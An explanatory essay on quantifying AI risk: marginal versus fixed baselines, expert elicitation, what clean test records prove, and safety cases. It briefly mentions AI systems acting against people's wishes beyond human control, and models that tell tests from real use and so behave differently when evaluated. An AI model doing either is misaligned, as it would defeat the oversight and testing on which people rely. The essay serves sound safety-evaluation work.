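If each new model is compared with the last one, small increases in risk compound. For example, if the yearly risk of a disaster starts at 1% and each release is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk reaches about 2.6% after ten releases (1% × 1.1¹⁰) and 6.7% after twenty. A rule that allowed each release to add up to 10% to the previous model's risk would approve all of them. A rule that capped the risk at 1.5%, or 50% above the starting level, would stop the fifth release, which would take the risk to 1.61%.

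The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include most of the leading American developers, calls this "risk creep" and accepts that it could happen. GAMAB is less vulnerable because it allows no increase in risk, but risk would still creep up in the same way if evaluators' tests couldn't detect a 10% increase.

Using competitors as the baseline also lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also question whether matching a careless rival leaves the total risk unchanged. Criminals may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to use, or may get more from the two models together than from either alone.

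For accidents, the number of users matters too. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of its 10 million users, or 100 people. If a company with 90 million users adopts the same weak safeguards, it will seriously harm another 900 people, even though its chatbot is no more dangerous to each user than the one already on the market.

A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, gives a more extreme example. Three companies each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89%. If one company quits, it falls only to 86%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is about 3 percentage points, even though together they will probably kill everyone. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a small marginal risk can accompany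 almost any total risk.

Courts have faced a similar puzzle. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some countries would still hold all five operators liable.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy for drift is to fix the baseline at a date before generative AI, or at least before the most capable models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

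The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others carry on, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, new bank software might make fraud easier, and anyone using a 2023 baseline would wrongly attribute the extra fraud to AI unless they corrected for it. A fixed baseline also doesn't show who should act. If ten releases have raised the risk from 1% to 2.6%, an eleventh that adds nothing would still be over the limit, and blocking it would leave the other ten in place.

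Reporting both figures deals with much of this. The change since a fixed date shows whether the total has grown too large, and the change since last month shows what one release contributes. Anthropic has moved in this direction, and its regular risk reports now have to assess both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds two precautions. Developers should leave a margin of safety, for example by comparing the limit with the upper end of an estimate's confidence interval instead of the middle. They should also never judge a downloadable model only against their own previous model, because they can't withdraw a model once people have copies.

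Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard for all companies, based on expected harm. This standard would stop the least careful company from setting the baseline, but only if a regulator could enforce it. It also requires an estimate of how much harm there would be without AI.

### Risks without a usable baseline

For cyberattacks, such an estimate exists but is very rough. Anterola and colleagues use about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If AI added 1% to the central figure, the extra $5 billion a year would be impossible to detect in totals this uncertain.

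Setting a threshold for biological attacks is harder still, because the kind people fear most has never happened and there is no past rate to start from. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but the true figure could be anywhere below it. Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate a threshold for biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a number.

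Murray and colleagues say that loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them, has no "baseline". Without AI this risk would be zero, so the marginal risk is the same as the total. An evaluator can only compare that total with an absolute limit.

### Asking experts

When records are missing, risk analysts ask experts. Murray and colleagues split a risk into parts that an expert can estimate separately:

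expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack five times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $3 million in harm. The expected harm is $6 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 25, the attempts per group to eight and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm triples to $18 million, although none of these increases alone would raise it by more than 60%. The marginal risk is therefore $12 million a year.

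Experts first make estimates on their own, then discuss and revise them, and the revised estimates are combined. For each number, they give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. A computer then draws thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a range for the total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small firms, with a baseline in which criminals make no significant use of AI.

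To test their reviewing process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test used only one expert, in a field with plenty of past attacks. Noticing the altered numbers also doesn't show that the original estimates were right.

If an event has never happened, outcomes can't show within a useful time whose estimate of its probability is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 90% if the first is right and 99% if the second is, so they would do little to show which expert is right. Errors that the experts share also multiply when an estimate combines several steps. If an attack has five steps and the experts put each step's chance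 of success at twice its true value, their final figure is 32 times too high.

Parts of an estimate can still be checked. For example, researchers can compare an assumed success rate for phishing emails with real data, and score the experts' forecasts of more common events. Making an estimate can also be useful even when its numbers are doubtful. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites WASH-1400, an American study of nuclear reactors. The study's probabilities were controversial, but it found that most of the danger came from apparently minor faults rather than the spectacular failures that regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with such minor faults.

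### What a clean test record proves

Testing avoids the need for experts' guesses, but a perfect record proves less than people tend to assume. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. To find the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p, we look for the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For instance, if a particular kind of biological attack has not happened in 30 years and the risk has stayed constant, the yearly chance could still be as high as about 10%.

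Suppose the city audits 3,000 random messages and finds no serious errors. The error rate could still be 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 1,000 errors in a million messages. If those errors are all missed pleas, the system would miss half of the year's 2,000 urgent pleas. The audit is weak because only about six of the 3,000 messages are likely to be urgent pleas.

To show that the system misses no more than 50 pleas a year, the city would need to audit 60,000 messages and find no missed pleas, which would take 1,000 hours of reading. Even a system that missed only 25 pleas a year would probably fail this test, because an audit of that size would contain 1.5 missed pleas on average and have only a 22% chance of containing none. The city could allow a few misses in the audit, but it would then have to read even more messages.

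For aviation's limit, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single system about 342,000 years. AI developers could finish in about four months by running a million copies at once. But those hours count as independent trials only if the copies face separate situations drawn from the conditions of real use. If a million copies all meet the same new kind of fraud, they may all fail. An update to the model can also make the old record irrelevant. And according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, leading models are getting better at telling tests from real use, so a clean record in tests may not predict how they behave elsewhere.

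Aircraft makers don't need three billion hours of test flights because they combine parts that fail independently. If three backup systems each fail once in 1,000 hours on average, and a crash requires all three to fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash in any given hour is one in a billion. Testing each system for 3,000 hours without a failure would support that figure, provided that nothing can disable all three at once.

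That condition is hard to meet with AI. If the city added a second system that also missed 10% of pleas, the two together would miss 1% if their errors were independent. Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, and with that correlation the two systems would miss 4.5%.

Developers therefore need other evidence, such as limits on what a system can do and people who can step in when it fails. Engineers combine such evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as a goal, and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and may create a false sense of safety. A developer who has shown that a system's failure rate is below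 1 in 3,000 should say so, instead of presenting a detailed argument as proof that the rate is below 1 in a billion.
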